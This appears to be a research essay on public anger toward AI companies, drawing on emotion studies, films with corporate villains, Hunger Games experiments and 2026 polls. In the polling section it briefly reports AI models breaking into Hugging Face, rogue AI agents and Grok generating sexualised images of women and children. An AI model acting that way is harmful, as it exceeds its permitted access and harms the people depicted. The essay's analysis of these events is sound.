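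Hyo Jung Kim and Glen Cameron applied this idea to a technology company in *Emotions Matter in Crisis* (2011). Their participants read news about a mobile phone whose battery had exploded. One version was written to make readers angry and the other to make them sad. Those who read the first version thought worse of the company, although both versions described the same accident.

The difference between fear and anger matters because, as Lerner and Keltner found, frightened people judge risks pessimistically and angry people judge them optimistically. Lerner and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment on a national sample of 973 Americans soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, reported in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003). They used writing tasks and news reports to make some people more afraid and others angrier. The frightened people also planned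 more precautions than the angry people. Anger increased support for a punitive policy, deporting foreigners who lacked valid visas.

Anger seems better than fear at getting people to take part in politics. In *Election Night's Alright for Fighting* (2011), Nicholas Valentino and colleagues combined an experiment with American election surveys going back to 1980 and found that anger mobilised people more than anxiety or enthusiasm did.

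If these results carry over to films, a story about a ruthless AI company might lead more people to protest than a story about a rogue machine would, but leave them less worried about AI itself. It might also make them more eager to punish the company than to take precautions against the technology.

### Who is to blame in films about AI?

Companies have been to blame in stories about artificial beings from the start. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", takes place at a firm that manufactures artificial workers and sells them around the world. Later films vary a good deal:

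| Film | What does the harm | Who is mainly to blame |
|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | HAL, a spaceship's computer | HAL, though officials made it keep a secret from the crew |
| *Alien* (1979) | An alien, with help from an android officer | The crew's employer, which wants the alien and considers the crew expendable |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Skynet, a defence system | Skynet |
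| *RoboCop* (1987) | Criminals and a police robot | An executive at the company that runs Detroit's police |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Ava, a robot that kills its maker | Largely the maker, who runs a search-engine company and keeps his robots locked up |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) | The Entity, an AI that seizes control of nuclear weapons | The Entity |
| *Mountainhead* (2025) | AI-generated fake videos that set off violence around the world | Technology billionaires, one of whom owns the platform |

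The films in the table do not move steadily from blaming machines to blaming companies. *Alien* came out five years before *The Terminator*, and the last two films came out within about a week of each other.

In *Terminator 2* (1991), the heroes break into Cyberdyne Systems, whose research will lead to Skynet. But the engineer in charge is hard to be angry with, because he didn't know what he was building and dies helping to destroy it. Hunter and Street (2023) argue in *Prometheus by the Bay* that by *Terminator Genisys* (2015) the danger comes from a company's attempt to dominate personal computing. They group this film with *Ant-Man* (2015) and *Venom* (2018), which aren't about AI, and describe the Silicon Valley capitalist as a new type of villain. Unlike Victor Frankenstein, the lone scientist of older films who wanted knowledge, these villains run corporations and want profit and power.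 The villain in *Venom*, for example, tests alien organisms on people against their will and uses the tests to punish whistleblowers.

Each of the three films earned more than $440 million, so many people have seen villains of this kind. But Hunter and Street studied the films, not their audiences. They also chose three films that fit their argument, so we can't tell from the article how common such villains have become.

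### *Artificial* and the real executives

Pandey (2026), in *Silicon Valley's horror shows*, lists four films from autumn 2026 about real technology executives. *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's drama about the 2021 leak of Facebook's internal documents, opened on 9 October. Two documentaries were due a week later: *Musk*, a four-hour film about Elon Musk, and *You Can See Everything*, about Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison over her blood-testing company Theranos.

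The fourth, Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, is the only one mainly about AI. It dramatises the days leading up to when OpenAI fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. According to *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon* (Coyle, 2026), Amazon MGM Studios dropped the nearly complete $40 million film in June 2026, a few months after Amazon announced that it was investing $50 billion in OpenAI. The independent distributor Neon then bought the film, which is due in cinemas on Christmas Day.

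*We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else* (Bogen, 2026) states as fact that Amazon was protecting its investment, and many people will assume the same. Coyle reports only the timing and Amazon's statement that the film would "be better served if it were released by a different studio". *Neon in Talks to Rescue Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman Biopic 'Artificial'* (Loving, 2026) reports that Netflix, Focus Features and others had also turned the film down, so Amazon's investment may not have been the only obstacle.

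Bogen, who saw *Artificial* at the New York Film Festival, describes Altman as its schemer and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as the hero who tries almost alone to stop a dangerous technology. Altman, who has seen only the trailer, said the film "looks like an awful movie", according to *Hollywood turns on big tech* (Sottile, 2026).

According to appraisal theory, anger requires a wrong and a named person who is responsible for it. But a review describes a film and one critic's reaction to it, so we can't use it to determine whether ordinary viewers will leave angry, or what they will be angry about.

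*Artificial* is also mainly about who runs a company, not about a catastrophe. Neon's description, which Pandey quotes, refers to a battle over "who should control the tech that could change the fate of humanity". The film's hero also builds AI, so a viewer could leave furious with Altman and conclude that OpenAI needs a better chief executive, without wanting anyone to slow AI down.

The effect of these films will be hard to separate from the public mood when they appeared. Pandey argues that Hollywood is reflecting the public's disillusionment with technology companies. If she is right, self-selection will be a problem here too, because people already angry with the industry may be the most likely to buy tickets for *Artificial*.

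### Three experiments with *The Hunger Games*

The best experimental evidence is on stories about ruthless governments. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) tested dystopian fiction, which is set in an oppressive imagined society, using Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* and Veronica Roth's *Divergent*. In *The Hunger Games*, a rich capital forces children from poor districts to kill each other on television, until a girl called Katniss becomes the symbol of an uprising. In *Divergent*, the heroine of a city that sorts everyone into factions fights officials who control people's minds.

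The first experiment, in April 2015, used 272 American adults recruited and paid through an online work site. The researchers randomly assigned them to *The Hunger Games*, *Divergent* or no story. Those who got a story read about 1,700 words from the start of the novel and watched 16 to 18 minutes of scenes from the films. Everyone then rated how justified various actions are "if a government is perceived as unjust", on a slider from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable").

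Both stories raised people's ratings of violent action. The average rating for armed rebellion was 13 without a story, 22 after *The Hunger Games* and 24 after *Divergent*. In their summary for the political science site Good Authority, Jones and Paris put the rise at about eight points for both violent action and the belief that violence is sometimes necessary to achieve justice.

A second experiment, with about 400 students from 28 colleges, tested whether any violent film would have the same effect. One group watched *The Hunger Games* and another watched car crashes and fistfights from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no political message. *The Hunger Games* raised the ratings by about as much as in the first experiment, while the *Fast and Furious* scenes had no significant effect.

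The third experiment, with 293 students at one university, tested whether real events would affect students as much as fiction. One group read and watched news about the violent protests against Thailand's government in 2013 and 2014. The news had little effect. Students given *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest 7 points higher and armed rebellion 6 points higher than the news group did.

These are the averages for *The Hunger Games* and the groups without a story, across all three experiments:

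| Action against an unjust government (0 to 100) | No story | *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Damaging property | 28 | 34 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

The rise is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that another 7% of people came to support armed rebellion. An average can rise by 7 points because everyone moves the slider a little or because a few people move it a long way. Even after *The Hunger Games*, the average was still much closer to "never" than to "always". The reported margins of error imply that ratings of armed rebellion had a standard deviation of roughly 23 points, so the effect was about

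7 / 23 ≈ 0.3 standard deviations.

That is close to the average of 0.32 for laboratory experiments with filmed and broadcast stories in Rahmani and colleagues' data.

Viewers were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When Jones and Paris asked participants what the study was for, only 2 of 973 guessed correctly.

The third experiment is weaker than the other two. Students given *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest and armed rebellion only 5 points higher than students who had seen nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to reach statistical significance.

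The comparison groups also don't fully isolate the effect of the story's politics. The *Fast and Furious* clips lasted less than six minutes, against nearly 18 for *The Hunger Games*, and viewers found them much less interesting. The Thai news was as long as the film clips, but it quoted the government's supporters and mentioned possible abuses by both sides. Its readers may have been unmoved because it was real, because it wasn't told as a story, or because it had no clear villain.

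Jones and Paris found no evidence that dark fiction makes citizens cynical, though many people worry that it does. Average trust in politicians was 39 out of 100 after *The Hunger Games* and 37 without it. The margin of error is about 4 points, so a large loss of trust is very unlikely. Participants also felt no less able to influence politics, although only the third experiment measured this.

### Were these audiences angry?

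Jones and Paris asked viewers about ten feelings, including "upset", "afraid" and "determined", but not "angry". In the second experiment, viewers of *The Hunger Games* averaged 40 out of 100 for "upset", 38 for "determined" and only 17 for "afraid". This pattern fits appraisal theory, because the film has an obvious culprit. But viewers could also have been upset because they were sad, for example at a scene in which Katniss buries a murdered girl.

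The evidence for anger comes from eight focus groups that the researchers held before the experiments. According to Good Authority, young people said that the "really rebellious feel" of dystopian fiction made them angry and ready for action. Some presumably sought out these stories because they liked feeling that way.

*May the odds be ever in your favor* (Vezzali, 2020) measured anger directly in a survey of 162 white adults in the United States and Britain. People who had read more of the *Hunger Games* books were angrier about the advantages that white Americans have over black Americans, or that British people have over refugees. The correlation was 0.23, so the number of books accounted for about 5% of the variation in anger. Angrier people were much more willing to sign petitions or join demonstrations (a correlation of 0.59). The number of films people had watched made no detectable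 difference once the analysis took account of the books.

People who already resent inequality may be more likely to like books such as *The Hunger Games*, so Vezzali tested the book's effect with an experiment in two Italian high schools. Some classes read it over six months and met to discuss it. Dolan (2020) reports in *Reading The Hunger Games can reduce prejudice and promote collective action* that pupils in these classes ended up angrier about inequality and more willing to act against it than pupils in the other classes.

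This experiment can't separate the effect of the story from the effect of the discussions. The researchers invited pupils to compare the novel with relations between Italians and immigrants, and a teacher could probably make pupils angry about inequality without a novel. After assigning the classes, Vezzali also dropped seven pupils who had not read the books as asked and 26 in the comparison classes who had never read or watched any of the series. The remaining groups were therefore no longer a random split, and 89 pupils from ten classes is a small sample.

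The survey and the experiment also differ on who responds. In the survey, reading was linked to anger only among people who disliked social hierarchies, whereas in the experiment the effect was concentrated among pupils who approved of them. The researchers suggest that the discussions made these pupils notice parallels they would have missed if reading alone. This explanation is reasonable, but they thought of it after seeing the results.

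### From tyrants to technology companies

Jones and Paris's results don't support the conclusion that a film about a ruthless AI company would make people more willing to attack its offices. Their participants gave opinions about what is justified, and did so within minutes of watching. Those who watched *The Hunger Games* did not say they were significantly more likely to sign a petition, contact their representative in Congress, volunteer or post about politics. Jones and Paris think it highly unlikely that fiction alone would send people into the streets.

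The question also asked people to suppose that a government was unjust. So participants could come to see rebellion against tyrants as more justified than before without considering their own government tyrannical, and their unchanged trust in politicians suggests that most of them did. Similarly, a film might persuade viewers that sabotage is a fair response to a murderous AI company without persuading them that OpenAI is murderous.

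*The Hunger Games* also shows violence as the remedy. Its heroine shoots at the government's aircraft, and people she has inspired blow up a dam. Viewers may have become more tolerant of rebellion because they admired the rebels, whether or not they were angry with the rulers. If so, films like *The Social Reckoning*, in which a whistleblower and a reporter oppose the company, would be more likely to increase approval of leaking documents than of violence.

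Nobody appears to have repeated the three experiments exactly, and related research suggests smaller effects. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) pooled four experiments with media that might be expected to increase support for political violence. The average effect was 0.08 standard deviations (95% interval −0.03 to 0.19), which would be about 2 points on Jones and Paris's slider. But the review covered many kinds of media, and Wolfowicz and colleagues considered the evidence low quality.

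Experiments on films with corporate villains are scarce. In one, reported in *Moving Pictures?* (2014), Todd Adkins and Jeremiah Castle randomly assigned students to watch *The Rainmaker*, in which a young lawyer sues an insurance company for refusing to pay for a dying man's treatment, or one of two other films. Those who saw *The Rainmaker* became more left-wing about health care, and the change was still there two weeks later. But so did those who saw *As Good as It Gets*, a romantic comedy in which a waitress struggles to get proper care for her sick son. A film can apparently change opinions on health policy without centring on a villainous company.

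Even when a film makes people angry, they may not act. Oliver Stone's *JFK* (1991) presents the assassination of President Kennedy as a plot involving officials and the military. For *The Psychological Impact of Viewing the Film "JFK"* (1995), Lisa Butler, Cheryl Koopman and Philip Zimbardo compared people leaving the film with others about to see it. Those leaving were angrier and believed more in a conspiracy, but were less inclined to vote or give money to a political campaign. Valentino and colleagues would lead us to expect the opposite. Perhaps viewers concluded that voting is useless against people who can kill a president and get away with it. A film in which an AI company always outwits its regulators could discourage its audience in the same way.

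Audiences can respond very differently when they see something to demand. *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama broadcast by the British channel ITV in January 2024, tells the true story of how the state-owned Post Office prosecuted hundreds of innocent branch managers because faulty software showed money missing from their accounts. Within ten days of the first episode, more than a million people had signed a petition to strip a former chief executive of an honour, she had agreed to give it back, and the government had promised a law to clear those convicted. Journalists had been reporting the scandal for over a decade, and a public inquiry was already under way, so the drama is the most likely reason for the sudden outcry.

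That case met all of appraisal theory's conditions for anger, and the government could partly correct the wrong by passing a law. Films about an AI catastrophe are less likely to make audiences angry, because the catastrophe has not happened. Viewers can dismiss the wrong as invented, and even those who believe the warning disagree about who is responsible and what the government should do.

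## How angry are people that a few companies decide about AI, and why?

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, but pollsters usually ask about concern, trust and policy, and have seldom asked about anger. There is therefore little evidence on anger, and it comes mostly from young people.

### American polls in autumn 2026

A Quinnipiac University poll of 30 September 2026, which followed warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. Another 29% said they trusted them "not so much", and 3% trusted them a lot.

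Even more people supported controls, with 86% backing independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, and 9% opposed. Offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

Among all adults, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. When the interviewers asked all respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The first answer doesn't show that the respondents who chose it blame AI companies, since they may have been thinking of criminals or foreign governments.

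The summer's incidents did not make Americans noticeably gloomier about AI in their daily lives. In March, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do them more harm than good. In September, 53% did.

In a second poll, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC questioned 2,140 adults in late September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Two-thirds disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue.

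How negative the public looks depends on the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys from that year. In one by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited, a ratio of nearly six to one. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good, a ratio of 1.6 to one. Much of the difference is probably due to Pew's middle option, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose.

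Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random. Polls that anyone can join may give very misleading results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a random sample.

In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report on a survey in 47 countries in which 68% of people were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both. Worry was the main emotion in many rich countries, while optimism was the main emotion in emerging economies. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in rich countries. About 70% of people across the survey thought AI needed regulation, but only 43% thought their country's existing laws were enough.

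### Who says they are angry?

Pollsters often left anger off the lists of feelings they offered. When Stevens Institute of Technology (2023) asked Americans which emotion they felt most strongly about AI, the choices included concern, anxiety, fear, hope, excitement and "other", but not anger.

Gallup's surveys of Americans aged 14 to 29 are an exception because Gallup asked directly whether AI makes them feel angry. The share who said it does rose from 22% to 31%. According to Axios, the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22% between 2025 and 2026, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. Even with only 1,000 respondents in each survey, the margin of error on the rise in anger would be just under 4 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

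But the question was about AI, not the companies that make it. The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that young people were concerned about AI's effect on their thinking skills and careers. A student could be angry that her classmates cheat with a chatbot without having a view on who should control AI.

For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), a polling firm recorded 1,087 American adults giving spoken answers to open questions. When asked whether they had strong feelings about any of six AI companies, most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart.

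They reacted very differently when asked about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The firm told them that Grok had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many without their consent, and more than 23,000 of children. The most common response, from 34%, was outrage and disgust, and many people blamed Musk personally. When the firm instead quoted an AI executive's warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs, the main feeling was fear.

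Appraisal theory predicts this pattern. The images were a wrong that had already happened, with an obvious person to blame, whereas the job losses were an uncertain threat. However, the question about Grok would probably have made people angry whoever owned the chatbot. It shows that Americans can become furious about something an AI company has done, which is different from being angry that a few companies have so much power.

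Many people also don't know who makes the decisions. In a poll published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, 44% of respondents had no opinion of Sam Altman, compared with 18% for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Among those with an opinion, 53% disliked Altman and 60% disliked Zuckerberg. If *Artificial* draws a large audience, more people will form an opinion of Altman, possibly an unfavourable one.

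### Why it might matter who decides

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, explained public anger with the formula "risk = hazard + outrage". Hazard is roughly what experts mean by risk, such as the expected number of deaths. Outrage is everything else that makes a danger unacceptable. His *Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (1991) lists features that make people see something as risky. Five of them depend largely on who is in charge: the risk is coerced, other people control it, it is unfair, the sources of information are untrustworthy and the process is unresponsive.

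Several of the other factors, such as being exotic, dreaded or catastrophic, would apply to advanced AI no matter who built it. Sandman's "outrage" therefore includes dread as well as anger. Nobody can calculate the formula, because hazard and outrage have no common unit. Its use here is to suggest that a danger of the same size could provoke more or less anger depending on how people came to face it.

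One reason people are angry is that they didn't consent to the risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr used figures on accidents and spending to estimate that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when someone else imposes them. The comparison is crude, because imposed risks also tend to differ in other ways. People can decide whether to use a chatbot, but they can't opt out of the risk of human extinction from AI.

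People also mind a decision more when the person making it gains from it. In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995), Sally Blount asked participants for the smallest share of a sum of money they would accept. If they refused the split, nobody got anything. For the same sum, they would accept less when chance had set the split than when a partner who would keep the rest had set it. When a neutral third party had set it, the smallest share they would accept fell in between.

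Many Americans see AI in similar terms. According to TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, respondents to a poll for the Economist expected AI to benefit high earners and technology giants and put low-paid workers at risk. YouGov, which ran the poll, surveys people who volunteer for its panel, so Roser's caution applies.

Having no say is another grievance. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task and a target for how much of it to finish. Students who could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target thought the procedure fairest. Those who could give it only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, still thought the procedure fairer than those who had no say.

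Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, described this lack of influence to the Associated Press. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", he added in the version of the story published by Fortune. He sounded more resigned than angry. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher, was frustrated with the president, who she felt was letting AI companies "do whatever they want".

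Theusch's sense of powerlessness might not go away if the government took over from the companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), researchers asked people in Britain to consider public officials using AI. Participants felt less in control than when humans did the work, and they trusted the government less if the text they read stressed risks such as decisions that nobody could fully contest. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), a philosophical paper, describes a computer refusing someone a loan while the loan officer says he can do nothing. The customer can't punish a program, so he directs his anger at whoever chose to use it.

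### Why trust is hard to win back

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), he asked 103 students how each of 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in the managers of a local nuclear plant. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, lowered trust a great deal, while a year without any problems raised it very little. The only event that raised it substantially was giving a board of local citizens and environmentalists the legal power to shut the plant down.

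That exception is relevant to AI companies because it gives outsiders a say rather than a promise that the managers will behave well. The 86% who want independent safety standards may be asking for something similar. But Slovic's students rated imaginary events, and they might have trusted a real board less once it started making decisions.

Later research suggests that the asymmetry has limits. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) also found that bad news about genetically modified food affected 396 people in Britain more than good news did. They asked whether this was partly because people more easily accept news that fits what they already believe. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which people's responses to news about the nuclear or food industry depended both on whether the news was good or bad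 and on how much they already trusted the industry. An AI company that most people already distrust would therefore find it especially hard to regain trust.

According to Gallup (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024.

### Would people prefer someone else to decide?

People want someone other than companies to make decisions about AI, but only by a small margin, and they disagree about who it should be. This is weak evidence that company control is the main reason for their anger. In a Pew survey described in the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it.

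Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Those who chose an option mostly preferred a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business, to private firms or the US government alone. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that someone trusts nobody with such a powerful technology, which would be closer to anger than to indifference.

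When the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine the development of superhuman AI, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

An experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to testing whether people care who makes decisions about AI. In December 2025, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they prioritised safety or innovation, whether they put the government or technology firms in charge, and whether they were national or international.

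People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, but only about 3 points more likely if it put the government in charge. These figures understate the preferences a little, because some pairs did not differ on the feature in question. If half the pairs were the same in that respect, and people therefore chose between them evenly, a safety-first proposal would win

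(0.56 − 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.50 = 62%

of its contests with an innovation-first one. The same calculation gives government control a win rate of only 53% against control by firms.

| Where or what | Government or technology firms in charge? |
|---|---|
| China, Germany, Britain, United States | Government preferred |
| India, South Africa | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Firms slightly preferred |
| AI in policing and warfare | Government preferred |
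| AI in the workplace | No clear preference |

The result fits poorly with the view that the public is mainly angry about corporate control. If anything, elite respondents, with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs, preferred government most strongly. But Lundgren and Tallberg asked about preferences between regulators, not about anger, and "technology firms" might sound less objectionable than three or four named executives. The experiment also did not hold the risk constant, so someone who thinks firms would regulate themselves badly might choose the government because it seems safer, even if she doesn't care who has the power.

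### Data centres, protests and lawsuits

People have few chances to vote on AI, but they can object when a company wants to build a data centre nearby. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% were in favour. Strong opponents alone made up 31% of all respondents. Quinnipiac's March poll put opposition to a local AI data centre at 65%. The two results fit together, because 30% of Annenberg's respondents took neither side. Of those who did,

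49 / (49 + 21) = 70%

were opposed.

According to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026), the reasons people gave in the Quinnipiac poll for opposing data centers included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). People might object to a steelworks for the same reasons, but these complaints also fit the idea that people resent paying for someone else's profits. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025.

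Protests aimed at AI companies have been smaller. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to demand that it stop developing advanced AI. That November OpenAI locked down its offices in the city after an alleged threat from someone who had been linked to a protest group. These cases involve a few people with strong feelings, so they don't show how common such feelings are. In June 2025 crowds in Los Angeles burned several driverless taxis, but they were protesting against immigration raids, so it is hard to know how much the cars' technology had to do with it.

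By June 2026, the discontent included boos at graduation ceremonies as well as protests, both of which Rose (2026) mentions in *Toward Representative AI Governance*. He argues that the industry is building the future without the people it is building it for. Rose works on AI at IBM, so he is not a natural critic of the industry, but this is his opinion, not a finding about why people booed.

The grievance is clearer in lawsuits, because plaintiffs have to state it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Their complaint, that the company had taken their work without consent and expected to profit from it, closely matches two of the reasons for anger described above. But people also sue for compensation, whether or not they are angry.

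Young people show little sign of boycotting AI. The Gallup respondents used AI slightly more often in 2026 than in 2025, even though more of them said it made them angry. Some may have had little choice because their teachers or employers expected them to use it.

Campaigners may have strengthened some of this opposition. Sandman (1991) claimed in *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage* that activists and the media amplify outrage but don't create it. That would explain why data centres have attracted more opposition than AI laboratories, since residents can see a threat to their electricity bills before campaigners get involved.

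### Would people feel the same whoever decided?

Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, suggested to Axios that young people may be angrier because AI is making it harder to find entry-level work. If so, the same job losses should make them just as angry under a government programme as under OpenAI. This view is supported by Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, in which respondents only slightly preferred government control and had no such preference when the proposals concerned the workplace.

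Other results from the same survey fit neither explanation well. Neither people's jobs nor their trust in technology firms made a significant difference to how much they wanted AI regulated, although some occupations are presumably more exposed than others. Their view of how risky AI is did make a difference.

The two explanations also overlap. A graduate who can't find work may be angry about the lost salary, about an executive who predicted the losses and carried on anyway, or about both. Slingshot Strategies' respondents were mainly afraid when they heard such a prediction, but when asked about Musk, several pointed out that he warns of AI's dangers while building it.

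Gallup could learn a good deal by asking the 31% whom or what they are angry with, in their own words. A stronger test would be an experiment in which everyone reads about the same AI system with the same chance of a catastrophe. Chance would determine whether a company or an elected body had approved it, and whether many people would lose their jobs. The researchers would then ask about anger and fear separately. With invented figures, the two explanations predict different results:

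| Who approves the system, and what happens to jobs | Angry, if both matter | Angry, if only jobs matter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company, many jobs lost | 45% | 45% |
| Elected body, many jobs lost | 30% | 45% |
| Company, no jobs lost | 30% | 15% |
| Elected body, no jobs lost | 15% | 15% |

The most important comparison is between the first two rows, which differ only in who makes the decision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 45% to 30%, the researchers would need about 170 people to read each version. If the true difference were only 3 points, like the preference for government control in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, they would need more than 4,000 per version.

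## How long does public anger at a technology's makers last?

Young Americans have become angrier about AI. Their anger could last, or it could pass by 2030. Earlier technologies offer some guidance, but pollsters mostly tracked opposition, worry and distrust, and seldom asked about anger. People can distrust a company long after they stop being angry with it, so polls on distrust can't show exactly how long anger lasted.

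### Why anger fades, and what can renew it

The economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that Americans rarely pay attention to one problem for long. In what he called the issue-attention cycle, experts know about a problem before most people do. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who at first feel confident that somebody can solve it. They later learn what a solution would require, including sacrifices by people who benefit from the status quo. Some get discouraged, some avoid the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. A newer problem then replaces it, and interest in the old one returns only in short bursts.

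Downs thought public concern was most likely to fade when a problem hurt only a minority, when its causes benefited a majority or a powerful few, and when it was no longer exciting. He expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than most, partly because people could blame it on a small group of rich and powerful "villains". People could easily blame AI companies in the same way.

Other researchers emphasise the lasting effects of a burst of public attention. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that it often creates agencies and rules that outlast the public's interest. In *Social Movement Continuity* (1989), Verta Taylor showed that small organisations kept the American women's movement alive from 1945 to the 1960s, when it had little public support, and passed on activists and ideas to the larger movement that followed.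 New incidents, a local building site or a political party can also keep a grievance going.

Both accounts can be right about the same issue. Suppose that an incident makes an extra 10% of people angry, and that half of any such increase wears off each year (both figures are invented). After a single incident, the increase shrinks from 10 points to 5, then 2.5. But if a similar incident happens every year, the increase just after each one is 10, then 15, then 17.5, and it approaches

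10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 points.

If incidents kept occurring, polls would show lasting anger even though the effect of each one faded quickly. Explaining a trend therefore requires knowing what happened between the polls.

### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze peaked in 1982. In June, between 700,000 and a million people demonstrated in New York, and by November voters had approved freeze proposals in nine of the ten states that held a vote. Supporters were angrier at governments than at the companies that made the weapons.

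Two years later, polls still found more than 70% of Americans in favour of a freeze, but the movement was shrinking. In 1987 its main organisation merged with an older peace group. David Meyer argued in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that politicians had absorbed the cause. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in 1983, the Democrats' presidential candidate endorsed the idea in 1984 and lost 49 states, and Reagan began to talk more about negotiation, so supporters could believe that somebody was dealing with the problem. Downs, by contrast, argued that people lose interest because they learn what a solution would cost.

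Fear of nuclear war declined too. In the polls Powell collected, the average share of respondents expecting a nuclear war fell by almost half between 1982 and 1991. Powell argues that more immediate concerns, such as unemployment, shaped how Americans responded to warnings of nuclear catastrophe. The end of the Cold War had also given people good reason to be less afraid by 1991.

A local target kept one protest going much longer. In 1981, women set up a camp outside the Greenham Common air base in England to oppose the American missiles due to arrive there. The last missiles left in 1991, but some of the women stayed until 2000. Very few remained by then, so the camp is evidence that a site can keep activists protesting, but not that it can keep the public angry.

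### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Opposition to nuclear power lasted longer, and new accidents renewed it. In a 1975 Louis Harris poll, 63% of Americans favoured building more reactors and 19% opposed it. Later polls that Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap compiled in *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (1994) show that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island left the public about evenly divided, and that opponents became a clear majority during the 1980s. In May 1986, just after the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union, 78% opposed new reactors in a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post.

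The short-term pattern looks more like Downs's cycle. Allan Mazur found in *Media Coverage and Public Opinion on Scientific Controversies* (1981) that opposition to nuclear power rose and fell with news coverage of it, including in the months after Three Mile Island. Repeated alarms therefore probably contributed a good deal to the long rise in opposition.

The turn against nuclear energy did eventually reverse. Gallup, which asks about nuclear energy in general, found 57% of Americans in favour in 1994, 62% in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. Gallup linked the 2016 low to cheap petrol, which made other sources of energy seem less necessary. Fuel prices had more to do with these changes than memories of 1979 did.

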